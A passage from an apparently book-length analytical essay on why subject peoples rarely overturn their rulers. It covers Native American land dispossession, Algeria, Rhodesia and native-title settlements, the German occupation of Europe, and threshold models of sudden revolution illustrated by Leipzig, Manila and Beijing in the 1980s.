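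Native nations in eastern North America could once play European powers against one another. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh fought beside the British in the War of 1812, and Britain sought a native territory between Canada and the United States but dropped the demand when it made peace in 1814. No outside power armed these nations on a large scale again. Their military disadvantage was also growing, but by then it may have mattered less than the fact that settlers outnumbered them.

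Once settlers are a large majority, most ways of ending their rule stop working. When Indigenous people are 0.3 percent of the population, a strike by them barely affects the economy, and a revolt cannot hold territory for long. Even a fair vote leaves the settlers in control. The settlers can't leave either, because within a few generations most of them were born in the country and have no right to live anywhere else.

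### How much land Native American nations lost

Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, made the first systematic estimate of the land Native American nations lost across the contiguous United States. They combined treaties, land cession records, court files and the tribes' own archives into a dataset covering 380 tribes, according to The Christian Century's *The forced migration of Native Americans pushed them to inferior land*. For each tribe, they compared the earliest lands they could document, often those it held before its last forced move in the 19th century, with the lands the federal government or a state recognizes today.

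Tribes historically had a documented presence on 7.01 million square kilometres and have a recognized presence on 0.43 million today, a reduction of 93.9 percent. Farrell and colleagues also calculated a larger loss, 98.9 percent, by counting land once for every tribe associated with it. For example, a valley of 100 square kilometres that three tribes shared counts as 300 square kilometres. This method gives a historical total of 54.9 million square kilometres, so each place was associated with about eight tribes on average.

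Every tribe in the data has less land than before, and about 42 percent have no recognized land. The others have on average 2.6 percent of their former area, and half of these tribes have 0.4 percent or less. The average distance between a tribe's old and new lands was 239 kilometres, and the longest was 2,774 kilometres.

The new lands are also worse in several ways. They have nearly two more days a year above 100°F (38°C) and 23 percent less rain, and are 19 percent less likely to lie over oil and gas. They are lower and less rugged, which might make them easier to farm, though having less rain makes farming harder.

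Farrell and colleagues measured present-day lands by exact boundaries but historical lands by whole counties, because tribes moved with the seasons and had no fixed borders. This exaggerates the loss, since a tribe that used one corner of a county is counted as having held all of it. Gaps in the records probably have the opposite effect, because they leave out places where tribes once lived. The present-day total also makes the loss look smaller, because it includes large areas of Oklahoma where non-Native people own most of the land. The percentages are therefore imprecise, but the loss would still be 88 percent if the true historical area had been only half as large.

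### Algeria and Zimbabwe

France invaded Algeria in 1830, the year of the Indian Removal Act, and its army and settlers also took land on a large scale. War, famine and disease killed hundreds of thousands of Algerians over the next forty years. But Algerians had long been exposed to European diseases, and relatively few Europeans came, so the native population recovered and remained a large majority. In 1954 Algeria had about a million settlers and 8.5 million Muslim Algerians, and the settlers needed Algerian labour for their farms and vineyards.

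Algeria's National Liberation Front began a war for independence in 1954. By 1960 the French army had broken up most of the Front's larger units inside the country but could not end the resistance, and President Charles de Gaulle decided to give way. In a referendum in January 1961, three quarters of voters approved Algerian self-determination. Settlers were too small a part of the French electorate to prevent this, just as West Indian planters could not stop the British Parliament from abolishing slavery. Some generals tried to seize power that April, but many conscripts refused to follow them. Algeria became independent in July 1962, and most of the settlers moved to France within the year.

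In Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the white government declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule. White people never made up much more than 5 percent of the population. Their farms and mines needed black workers, as South Africa's did, and most of their regular soldiers and policemen were black too. Guerrillas fought the government from bases in Zambia and, after Portugal left in 1975, in Mozambique. South Africa, the government's main supporter, pressed it to negotiate, and in 1980 the country became independent under an elected black government. White farmers then held roughly 40 percent of the land. They still had nearly 30 percent in 2000, when the government began seizing their farms, so the majority regained political control twenty years before it regained most of that land.

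| Place and year | Indigenous share of population | Need for Indigenous labour | Where settlers could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1900 | 0.3% | low | nowhere, for most |
| Australia, 1901 | about 2% | low, except in the north | nowhere, for most |
| Algeria, 1954 | about 90% | high | France |
| Rhodesia, mid-1970s | about 95% | high | South Africa or Britain, for many |

These conditions occur together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Small settler populations need native workers, and recent arrivals often still have a country to return to. A home country willing to withdraw was apparently not necessary, since Britain had no troops in Rhodesia after 1965 and could not give the Rhodesian government orders. Timing also complicates the comparison, because by 1962 most governments opposed colonial rule and rebels could get modern weapons from abroad, whereas settlers had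 taken nearly all of North America before either was true.

France was able to leave New Caledonia, its territory in the Pacific, and let the inhabitants vote on independence. But the indigenous Kanak are only about 41 percent of the population, and voters rejected independence by 57 to 43 percent in 2018 and 53 to 47 percent in 2020. Supporters of independence boycotted the final vote, in 2021. France's ability to withdraw was not enough without an indigenous majority. This is only one case, but together with Rhodesia it suggests that the indigenous share of the population matters more than the home country's readiness to leave.

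### Native title in Australia

Where settlers are the majority, indigenous peoples have regained land and authority mainly through the settlers' own courts and parliaments. In 1992 Australia's High Court ruled for Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people from the Torres Strait Islands, who had sued Queensland for recognition of their land rights. Until then Australian law had treated the continent as if nobody had owned it before 1788. The judges in *Mabo* decided that native title had survived wherever indigenous people had kept their connection to the land and the government had not extinguished their rights, for example by selling the land. This left little for Aboriginal people to recover in areas where settlers had taken most of the land. Courts have since recognized native title over more than a third of Australia, mostly in remote areas, and much of it gives a right to use land alongside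 other people rather than to exclude them.

Native title also gives limited protection against mining. The Yindjibarndi people of Western Australia filed their claim in 2003. While it was pending, the state granted leases to the mining company Fortescue, which began mining iron ore in 2012, five years before a court recognized the Yindjibarndi's title. In 2026 the Federal Court awarded them A$150 million for cultural loss, the largest native title payment so far, though they had asked for A$1.8 billion (NITV, *Record compensation payout for Yindjibarndi people after years long legal battle*, 2026).

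The Yindjibarndi had sought more than A$800 million for economic loss, as a share of the mine's value, and received A$136,757 plus interest. According to Mondaq's *Yindjibarndi And WA Government To Appeal*, the judge took the ordinary sale price of the land, counted exclusive rights at the full price and shared rights at half, and then made deductions because the mine had not extinguished the native title. Both sides have appealed, and so has Fortescue (McNamara, 2026, *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court’s native title compensation ruling*).

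### *McGirt* and the reservations of Oklahoma

In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the United States Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never abolished the reservation of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, one of the peoples expelled from the Southeast in the 1830s. Oklahoma had acted for more than a century as if the reservation no longer existed. State courts then applied this reasoning to other reservations, which together cover about 43 percent of Oklahoma, according to The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Has Another Tribal Sovereignty Test on Its Hands*.

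*McGirt* moved the power to prosecute serious crimes by Native Americans on the Muscogee reservation from the state to federal and tribal authorities, but it did not return any land to the Muscogee. Tribal governments have used their new powers extensively. The Choctaw Nation's court caseload has grown by 1,000 percent, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026).

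Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, argues in The Wall Street Journal's *Nearly Imposed Anarchy on Oklahoma* (2026) that the ruling endangered the public and made justice depend on ancestry. His state told the Supreme Court that it had lost jurisdiction over 18,000 prosecutions a year. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Weighs Another Historic Shift on Tribal Sovereignty* reports that the journalists Rebecca Nagle and Allison Herrera checked the outcomes of such cases and found only 33 state prisoners who had gone free without new charges.

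The Supreme Court narrowed the effect of *McGirt* in 2022, when it ruled in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* that states may prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. In April 2026 it declined to hear the appeal of Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who lives and works on the reservation and objected to paying state income tax. Bartlesville Radio's *U.S. Supreme Court Not Hearing New Case Regarding McGirt* (2026) explains that Oklahoma's ruling against her therefore stands, but the refusal does not mean the Supreme Court agrees with it.

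Two more disputes were before a federal appeals court in November 2026. One concerns whether Tulsa's district attorney can try Native Americans from other tribes for minor crimes on the Muscogee reservation. The judges seemed to favour the Muscogee, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *U.S. appeals court questions Tulsa DA over non-Muscogee jurisdiction* (2026). In the other, the Osage Nation wants the court to reopen a 2010 ruling that its reservation had ceased to exist. The court has already rejected a similar argument about the Citizen Potawatomi reservation because the tribe gave up its interests "forever and absolute" in an 1891 statute.

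### The Waitangi settlements

Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, and the colonial government later took most Māori land by purchase, war and confiscation. In 1975 New Zealand set up the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty. In most cases the Tribunal can only make recommendations, so each group negotiates a settlement with the government and Parliament passes it into law.

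The settlement with Whanganui Māori in September 2026 followed nine years of talks. It provides NZ$30 million in financial and commercial redress, another NZ$15.5 million for cultural revival, an apology and the return of 27 sites. The grievances included the Crown's purchase of 89,000 acres in 1848. The minister responsible told Parliament that the settlement "can never fully compensate" Whanganui Māori (Te Ao Māori News, *‘Generations of hurt’*, 2026).

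While passing such settlements, the government was also reducing the treaty's place in other laws. In February 2026 the cabinet agreed to repeal or weaken treaty provisions in 18 statutes. The Tribunal found that this breached the treaty and would be "a significant constitutional regression" (Otago Daily Times, *Waitangi Tribunal issues scathing report into govt’s Treaty reforms*), but ministers refused to stop.

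New Zealand then held an election in November. Two parties whose support the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, needs for a majority want to close the Tribunal, one of them within 100 days, as Te Ao Māori News' *Where the parties stand on Māori policy as post-election talks loom* (2026) reports. But the right-wing parties finished one seat short of a majority, according to the Associated Press' *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026), so Luxon also needs Opportunity, a new centrist party that campaigned on honouring existing settlements. He had not formed a government when officials published the final count on 27 November.

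### Nations that survived

Many indigenous scholars dislike accounts in which settlers simply won. Kauanui warns that people who cite Wolfe without engaging with indigenous peoples can repeat the elimination he described (*A Structure, Not an Event*, 2016). The United States recognizes more than 570 tribal nations, which run their own courts, police and schools. In the 2020 census, 9.7 million people identified as Native American or Alaska Native, alone or together with another race, though some of the growth since 1900 comes from changes in how people describe themselves. New Zealand had about 42,000 Māori in 1896. Māori now make up about 17.5 percent of its population, and officials expect that share to reach 20 percent by 2038 (The Straits Times, *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand's political landscape*).

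As the objection says, these peoples kept governments and laws that are older than the settler states, and they won recognition of them through decades of lawsuits and protest. "Partial reversal" therefore describes their position better than "never reversed". But what they have regained still depends on institutions that settlers control. *Mabo* held that no Australian court could question Britain's claim to sovereignty over the country. *McGirt* accepted that Congress could still abolish the Muscogee reservation if it said so clearly. New Zealand's Parliament could close the Waitangi Tribunal by a simple majority.

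Māori have some protection because their numbers are growing and parties compete for their votes. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are less than 4 percent of Australia's population, so they depend much more on persuading other voters. In 2023, about 60 percent of Australian voters rejected a proposal for a permanent Indigenous body to advise Parliament.

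## Occupied Europe, 1940–1945

Aboriginal Australians in 1901 were too few for a strike to threaten the settlers' rule. The peoples Germany conquered from 1939 to 1941 outnumbered the Germans by about two to one, and Germany needed what their factories, mines and farms produced. Yet none of these peoples drove the Germans out until Allied armies were advancing on their country or on the Germans' route home.

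### How a few Germans governed many people

Germany ruled France mainly through the French state. Marshal Philippe Pétain's government signed an armistice in June 1940, moved to Vichy and kept running the civil service under German supervision. In mid-1942 Germany had about 3,000 policemen in the occupied part of France, while the French police numbered about 100,000. When the Germans wanted to deport Jews from Paris that July, French police arrested some 13,000, including about 4,000 children. The Vichy government helped deport 75,721 Jews in all, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

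Where people fought back, the Germans relied on reprisals. In Serbia in 1941, the army ordered its troops to shoot 100 hostages for every German killed and 50 for every German wounded. That October, guerrillas near Kragujevac killed ten German soldiers and wounded 26, so the quota was 2,300. The army shot at least that many men and boys, most of them from the town.

Reprisals made the collective action problem worse, because a guerrilla now endangered his neighbours as well as himself. But they also brought the guerrillas recruits, since staying out of the fighting no longer kept anyone safe. In Serbia the uprising had collapsed by December 1941, and the main resistance moved to the mountains of Bosnia.

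### What Germany took from France

France also had to pay for its own occupation. Germany demanded 400 million francs a day, far more than its troops cost, and left Vichy to find the money. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how this worked. The Banque de France, the central bank, credited francs to a German account, and the Germans spent them on French goods at an exchange rate that overvalued their own currency by half or more. French negotiators complained that with so much money the Germans could buy the whole of France. Vichy tried to hold back inflation by controlling prices and selling bonds to the public.

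| Year | Payments (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

After adjusting for inflation, France's payments to Germany came to 111 percent of what France had produced in 1939. The Allies had set Germany's effective reparations after the First World War at 83 percent of a year's output, and Germany defaulted on them. The yearly shares are somewhat too high because the GDP figures leave out much of the black market, but the transfer would still be very large after a generous correction. The historian Alan Milward estimated that the occupied countries together gave Germany 40 percent as much revenue as its own taxes did. France provided 42 percent of that, equal to about a sixth of Germany's tax revenue.

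The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that Vichy voluntarily gave Germany more money and labour than the armistice required, because in 1941 its leaders expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a good position in a German Europe.

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, uses this and other occupations to argue that a ruthless invader can profit from a modern industrial society, because economic development gives an occupier more means of coercion and the occupied more reasons to cooperate. A factory worker in Lille, for example, needed wages and a ration card, and could not retreat to the hills and live by herding. Many earlier writers, by contrast, had thought nationalism would make such countries too troublesome to exploit.

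Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996) calls Liberman's answer firm but heavily qualified, since he claims only that conquerors can use seized economies for their own purposes, not that they recover the cost of the war. With that qualification, the French figures support him. They also show that rulers can depend on the ruled without being vulnerable to them. Germany needed French workers and officials, but most of them kept working.

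### Why people collaborated or resisted

*Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, 2018) rejects patriotism as the explanation for resistance in France because collaborators and resisters were both nationalists. Right-wing leaders expected Germany to win and used collaboration to persecute the French left, which pushed the left into resistance. Patriotism may still help explain why anyone resisted at all, but it cannot explain why some patriots joined Vichy's police while others blew up trains.

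Personal loyalty to Pétain also mattered. He commanded the French army at Verdun in 1916, and just over half of France's line regiments served under him there. *Heroes and Villains*, by Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, examined intelligence files on 95,314 collaborators and found that the home towns of those regiments produced 7 percent more collaborators than other towns. The army had rotated its regiments through Verdun in an arbitrary order, so the difference probably reflects Pétain's influence.

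It is unclear whether self-government under Vichy reduced resistance. The political scientists Jeremy Ferwerda and Nicholas Miller compared places on either side of the line between the Vichy and German zones. They found less resistance on the Vichy side and concluded that giving power to French officials had reduced it. *Lines of Demarcation* (Kocher and Monteiro, 2016) challenged this result, using data from about 160,000 file cards that French historians had compiled on events of the occupation. According to Monteiro and Kocher's summary in *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, resisters attacked more often on the German side because more of the strategic railways were there. The Germans had drawn the line partly to keep those railways.

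The resistance's violence was closely tied to Allied plans, since wrecking a railway is most useful when an army is about to land. Without an invasion to support, many of the attacks would have had little purpose.

### Yugoslavia and Albania

Yugoslavia had the strongest resistance. Germany and its allies divided the country in April 1941. The communist-led Partisans under Josip Broz Tito fought them and the royalist Chetniks, some of whose commanders made deals with the occupiers. In September 1943 the Germans estimated that the Balkans had 145,000 guerrillas, about 90,000 of them Tito's. Germany had about 600,000 personnel in the region, and 700,000 by the end of the year. Hitler refused to withdraw even from southern Greece, partly because the Balkans supplied about half of Germany's oil and all of its chrome.

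The Partisans governed large mountain areas for months at a time, but they could not stop a serious offensive by a better-armed enemy. Two German operations in December 1943 cost them about 11,000 casualties, though their main units escaped the encirclement and kept fighting.

In August 1944 Soviet forces broke through in Romania. Romania and Bulgaria changed sides, and the German army in Greece had to withdraw northward or be trapped. The Partisans moved into Serbia in large numbers, but they had mostly light infantry weapons. A Soviet mechanized corps brought tanks and heavy guns, and the two armies took Belgrade together on 20 October. Nearly 3,000 Partisans died in the assault on the city. About 4,350 Soviet soldiers were killed or went missing in the wider offensive.

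The fighting that followed shows how much the Partisans had needed this help. More than 13,000 Partisans died on the Syrmian Front, a line west of Belgrade that German and Croatian troops held until April 1945, even though the Partisans now had Soviet weapons and sometimes fought alongside Soviet and Bulgarian units.

Albania is the best candidate for a country that liberated itself, because no large Allied army entered it. Its communist-led partisans took the capital, Tirana, in November 1944 after almost three weeks of fighting. But that June, a German operation in the south had killed or captured more than 2,500 of an estimated 9,000 guerrillas, while only 120 Germans died. By November the Germans were leaving because the Soviet advance threatened to cut them off, not because the partisans had become much stronger than they were.

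Resistance had more influence over who governed afterward. Tito and the Albanian leader Enver Hoxha had their own armies when the Germans left, so they did not need Soviet troops to stay in power, and both later broke with Moscow.

### France and Warsaw in 1944

When the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, the French resistance had perhaps 100,000 members, many of them unarmed. Resistance members cut railways in about 950 places that night. The armoured division *Das Reich* took more than two weeks to reach Normandy from southwestern France, a journey that should have taken a few days. Sabotage explains only part of the delay, because air attacks and orders to hunt guerrillas on the way also slowed the division.

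Timing greatly affected how French uprisings fared in 1944. In July about 4,000 resisters held the Vercors, a plateau in the Alps, and waited for Allied troops and heavy weapons that did not come. Some 10,000 German troops overran the plateau within days and killed about 640 fighters and 200 civilians. Resisters in Paris rose up on 19 August, when the Allies were close. A French armoured division reached the city centre five days later, and the German commander surrendered the next day.

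The leaders of the Polish resistance, the Home Army, wanted to free Warsaw just before the Soviet army arrived, so that Poles loyal to the government in exile would be in charge. The Home Army rose on 1 August with 40,000 to 50,000 fighters and weapons for only a fraction of them. Soviet tanks were near the eastern suburbs, but the Soviet army did not take the city.

The Germans crushed the 1944 Warsaw Rising in 63 days. In the Wola district they shot tens of thousands of civilians in about a week. Some 15,000 fighters and 150,000 to 200,000 civilians died in the rising. The Germans then expelled the survivors and demolished much of the city before Soviet forces took it in January 1945.

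Historians still argue about why the Soviets stopped. A German counterattack had badly damaged their leading tank army in the first days of August, and their supply lines were long. In September, Polish troops under Soviet command crossed the river and suffered heavy losses. But for weeks Stalin refused to let British and American aircraft land on Soviet airfields after dropping supplies. Exhaustion may explain the halt in early August, but not the refusal, which makes sense only if Stalin was content to see the Home Army destroyed.

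| Case | Resistance forces | Deaths | Role of outside powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | about 90,000 Partisans in late 1943 | about a million people, many killed by other Yugoslavs | Soviet army helped take Belgrade | Partisans took power |
| Albania | tens of thousands by late 1944 | 28,000, by the postwar government's count | British arms; Soviet advance forced a German retreat | partisans took power |
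| France | perhaps 100,000 in June 1944 | tens of thousands of resisters | Allied armies defeated the Germans | republic restored |
| Warsaw | 40,000–50,000 | about 15,000 fighters and 150,000–200,000 civilians | Soviet army halted nearby | German victory |

### How much resistance achieved

Resistance tied down German troops, but the 700,000 in the Balkans are a poor measure of how many. Germany would have kept some of them there anyway to guard against an Allied landing. Many were older or recovering from wounds and had obsolete vehicles, so they would have added less to the eastern front than their number suggests. Serbia had only about 10,000 German troops in June 1944.

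Intelligence work may have achieved more for each person it put at risk. Polish agents supplied more than 40 percent of the reports that British intelligence received from occupied Europe, including information on German rockets. But such reports were useful only because Britain had the aircraft and armies to act on them.

Resisters could also save lives even when they could not end the occupation. Nalewajko (2025), in *Allies of the Weak*, finds that fewer Jews died in the Holocaust from areas where the French resistance was present. To test whether resistance was the cause, she uses local deaths in the First World War, which had led more people to join the resistance in the Second. This method works only if those deaths did not affect Jewish survival in some other way. That assumption is open to doubt, since Cagé and colleagues found that service in the First World War affected collaboration.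 Her case studies show individual resisters hiding Jews with methods they had learned fighting the Germans.

### If Germany had defeated every outside power

If Germany had beaten the Soviet Union, and Britain and the United States had surrendered or made peace, the resistance would have lost its supply of arms, its foreign bases and the armies it was helping. In mid-1943 Germany had about three million soldiers on the eastern front. Moving a quarter of them to the Balkans would have roughly doubled its forces there, and the new troops would have been better than those already in place. Germany would have needed many of the others to hold Soviet territory or work in its factories, but the Partisans could hardly have done better against this larger army than they did in 1943. They might have survived in the mountains for years without taking a city.

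A German victory would also have changed expectations. In 1944 Croatian and Serbian auxiliaries deserted in growing numbers, largely because they could see that Germany was losing. Had Germany won, anyone who wanted to be on the winning side would have stayed loyal. Similarly, in the formal model in *National Identity after Conquest*, a conqueror can try to make people adopt its national identity by discriminating against those who refuse, but whether this works depends on how long the occupied population expects the occupation to last.

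The nearest real case is the guerrilla war against Soviet rule in Lithuania and western Ukraine after 1944. The guerrillas hoped that the West would go to war with the Soviet Union, but it did not, and Soviet forces had defeated the guerrillas by the mid-1950s. About 20,000 Lithuanian guerrillas died. Lithuania and Ukraine became independent only in 1990–91, as the Soviet state was breaking up.

Nazi rule might also have decayed from within. The army, the SS and the Foreign Office ran rival chains of command in the Balkans and often obstructed one another. Hitler turned 56 in 1945 and was in poor health. He had named Hermann Göring as his successor, but Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had his own troops. A struggle between them could have given the conquered peoples a chance to break free. German officers had tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, but the war was going badly by then, and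 a victorious army would have had less reason to turn on him.

Germany wanted France's output, so people in France could have waited for such a split and might have used their labour to bargain in the meantime. Poles would have had much less time. According to The Wilson Quarterly, Hitler planned to eradicate the conquered Slavic states. Germany wanted their land for settlers, as Americans had wanted Cherokee land. Poles were still there to replace communist rule when it ended after about 45 years, but Nazi planners intended to remove at least four fifths of them within about 30.

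## Mass noncooperation and the defection of soldiers and police

The German occupation of France depended on the daily work of French police, clerks and railwaymen, most of whom kept working. The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1928–2018) argued throughout his career that such people could bring down a ruler by stopping work. In the 1980s, several dictatorships collapsed within days when soldiers or officials refused to act against unarmed crowds, but others faced equally large crowds and survived.

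### What rulers need from the people who obey them

Sharp argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers have no power of their own. A president cannot personally collect the taxes, run the power stations and guard the prisons. He needs other people to believe they ought to obey him and to supply skills, money and the means to punish. If enough of them stop, he can no longer rule, even if nobody has fired a shot. Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, including strikes, boycotts and refusing to pay taxes. He recommended them because they work, and most people who have used them were not pacifists.

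Sharp is right that every ruler needs somebody's obedience, but he may not need the obedience of the people he oppresses. Georgia's planters needed nothing from the Cherokee. Indonesia needed little from the Timorese, and its invasion of East Timor in 1975 and the occupation that followed killed close to a third of them. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) describes how the Timorese overcame this problem. Their guerrillas never had more than 1,500 active fighters. From 1988, a network of young activists instead tried to influence people whom the Indonesian dictator, Suharto, did need. They protested alongside Indonesian students in Indonesian cities, and in 1994 a group of Timorese and Indonesians climbed into the American embassy compound in Jakarta and stayed for twelve days. Campaigners in the United States persuaded Congress to cut money for training Indonesian officers.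 After an economic crisis and mass protests forced Suharto out in 1998, his successor allowed a referendum, and almost 80 percent of voters chose independence.

Soldiers and police are the one group every ruler needs. A soldier who refuses an order alone goes to prison or worse, but if a whole division refuses, the government may fall. Soldiers therefore face the same collective action problem as civilians, and they too watch what others do.

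### Hidden preferences and sudden collapse

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran models how people behave in this position. He assumes that everyone has a private opinion of the government and a public one, which can differ. Like Tullock, he also assumes that nobody expects to change the outcome alone. People choose a side in public by weighing the rewards and punishments that come with it, which depend on how many others have taken that side, against the discomfort of pretending. Kuran includes this discomfort, which Tullock left out, to explain why some of the Shah of Iran's supporters stayed loyal in 1979 even after loyalty had become dangerous.

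In a simple version of the model, let *x* be how much a woman privately wants change, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of people she expects to side with the opposition. Suppose the social reward for joining a camp equals that camp's share of the population, and the comfort of honesty equals 1 minus the gap between what she says and what she thinks. Siding with the opposition is then worth *S* + *x* to her, and siding with the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). The opposition is at least as attractive once *S* reaches 1 − *x*. If *x* is 0.7, her threshold is 30 percent, meaning she will join only when she expects at least that share of people to side with the opposition.

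The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already used thresholds to study riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square, but ten are enough to show how his model works. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. Suppose the ten thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone, which brings out the person with threshold 1. Those two bring out the third, and so on until all ten are protesting.

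Now make the second person slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1. The first person still protests, but nobody is willing to be second, so she remains alone. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. How far the protest gets depends on whose threshold changes:

| Change to the thresholds 0–9 | People who end up protesting |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| 0 becomes 1 | 0 |
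| 1 becomes 2 | 1 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 5 |
| 8 becomes 9 | 8 |

The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general rule. For everyone to join, more than *L* people must have thresholds of *L* or less, for every *L* from zero up to one less than the size of the group. Ten people who all hate the government and would each protest if one other person did will all stay at home, because none will go first.

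Macy and Evtushenko also found that real crowds may be less fragile than this. People in Granovetter's model follow their thresholds exactly, but when Macy and Evtushenko let them join slightly before or after their thresholds were reached, at random, most of the unpredictability disappeared. If there was a gap in the thresholds, someone usually joined early by chance. A protest could even start without anyone whose threshold was zero, and these effects grew with the size of the group. So one cautious person could hardly have stopped a march of 70,000, though a shortage of people willing to join early still might have.

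Such collapses surprise people because no one can see the thresholds at which others would join the opposition. If everyone who dislikes the government pretends to support it, neither the police nor the opposition can tell how close it is to falling. Kuran reports that a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he fled. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, privately doubted that the Shah could be overthrown. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see the revolution in Russia. In a survey of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, about three quarters said that the peaceful revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

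After a revolution, people speak freely about their long-held grievances, and historians can use these to make the revolution look inevitable. Kuran argues that the grievances were real but cannot by themselves explain the timing, since people can be miserable for decades without rebelling. A cascade starts when people come to expect more others to join, or when joining becomes less risky.

Kuran's theory is hard to test in advance because it depends on opinions that people hide. Evidence collected after a revolution is also doubtful, since people who served the old government then have good reason to claim that they always opposed it. The theory is more convincing as an explanation of why forecasts fail than as an account of any particular revolution.

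### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

Soviet tanks saved East Germany's communist government from a mass uprising in 1953. Soviet troops also crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, gradually withdrew this military support. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its own system, and announced that six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In August 1989 he accepted a non-communist prime minister in Poland. More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were still in East Germany that autumn, but they stayed in their barracks.

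Gorbachev's policy made protest less dangerous without changing what anyone thought of communism. In Kuran's model, that lowers everybody's threshold at once. East German officials could also no longer expect the Soviet Union to rescue them if they ordered a massacre and failed to end the protests.

In Leipzig, people marched on Monday evenings after prayers at St Nicholas Church. About 20,000 came on 2 October, and the police beat some of them. On 6 October the local newspaper printed a letter in which a commander of the workers' militia threatened to defend socialism with weapons. Two days later Erich Honecker, the party leader, told regional party chiefs to prevent further "riots" from the outset. The authorities assembled several thousand police, soldiers and militiamen in Leipzig for the next march. East Germany's leaders had publicly defended the killings in Beijing that June, and rumours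 spread that the city's hospitals were preparing for gunshot wounds.

About 70,000 people came anyway. That afternoon a theologian, a cabaret performer and the conductor Kurt Masur had written an appeal for calm and dialogue with three district party secretaries, who signed it without permission from Berlin. Loudspeakers broadcast it across the city centre. Some militiamen had already refused to report for duty, partly because they might meet colleagues or relatives in the crowd.

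The district's acting party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, called Egon Krenz, the member of the national leadership responsible for security, and asked what to do. Krenz said he would call back. Hackenberg and the local police commander could not wait, and at about half past six they ordered their forces to pull back and act only in self-defence. By the time Krenz called back to approve, the marchers had nearly finished their circuit of the city's ring road.

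Historians have not found a written order to shoot that evening. Honecker's instruction was vague, but carrying it out against such a large crowd would have required violence, and nobody in Leipzig or Berlin wanted to take responsibility for that. The decisive refusals came from middle-ranking officials rather than mutinous soldiers. The march a week later was much larger. Honecker's colleagues removed him the next day, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

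### Manila, February 1986

Soldiers defected much more openly in the Philippines. Ferdinand Marcos had ruled since 1965, for many years under martial law. In 1983 Benigno Aquino, his most prominent opponent, returned from exile and was shot at the airport while in the custody of a military escort. His widow, Corazon Aquino, ran against Marcos in an election in February 1986. Marcos declared himself the winner, though election monitors disagreed. She called for civil disobedience, and people withdrew their money from banks controlled by his friends, boycotted the state media and went on strike.

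Meanwhile some officers were planning to seize the presidential palace. Marcos discovered the plot, and on 22 February the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, barricaded himself with a few hundred men in a military camp in Manila. Fidel Ramos, the deputy chief of staff, joined the mutiny and took over a second camp across the road. They had so few men that Marcos could probably have defeated them that night. But the archbishop of Manila, Jaime Sin, went on the radio to ask people to protect the mutineers, and by the next day hundreds of thousands filled the avenue between the camps.

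The armed forces chief, Fabian Ver, sent marines in armoured vehicles. Nuns and families blocked the road, and the marines' commander, Artemio Tadiar, threatened to advance but turned back. Early on 24 February, Colonel Antonio Sotelo, who had orders to attack the rebels with his helicopters, landed them inside Ramos's camp and changed sides. Colonel Braulio Balbas had howitzers and mortars within easy range of the same camp. When his superiors told him to fire, he replied that he was still positioning the guns, and he kept saying so until the chance to attack had passed.

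Balbas hid his real preference until he could see who was winning, as Kuran describes civilians doing. Marcos had also made obedience riskier for his officers by refusing, on live television, Ver's request to bomb the camps. Other commanders were still passing down orders to attack, so an officer who killed civilians might have had no one to defend him. The United States, whose aid kept Marcos in power, then told him to go. American helicopters took him from the palace on 25 February, and Aquino became president.

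Stephan and Chenoweth use Manila as an example of nonviolent resistance, and the crowd's behaviour justifies this. But armed plotters started the mutiny, and without them the soldiers would have had no rival command to join. The crowd protected the plotters, because nobody could reach them without killing unarmed people in front of television cameras.

### Beijing, June 1989

China's government also had trouble with its army at first. Students had occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing for weeks when the government declared martial law on 20 May 1989. Crowds surrounded the first troop convoys, talked to the soldiers and gave them food, and the troops withdrew. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, based about 90 miles from the city, refused to lead his men into Beijing. A military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

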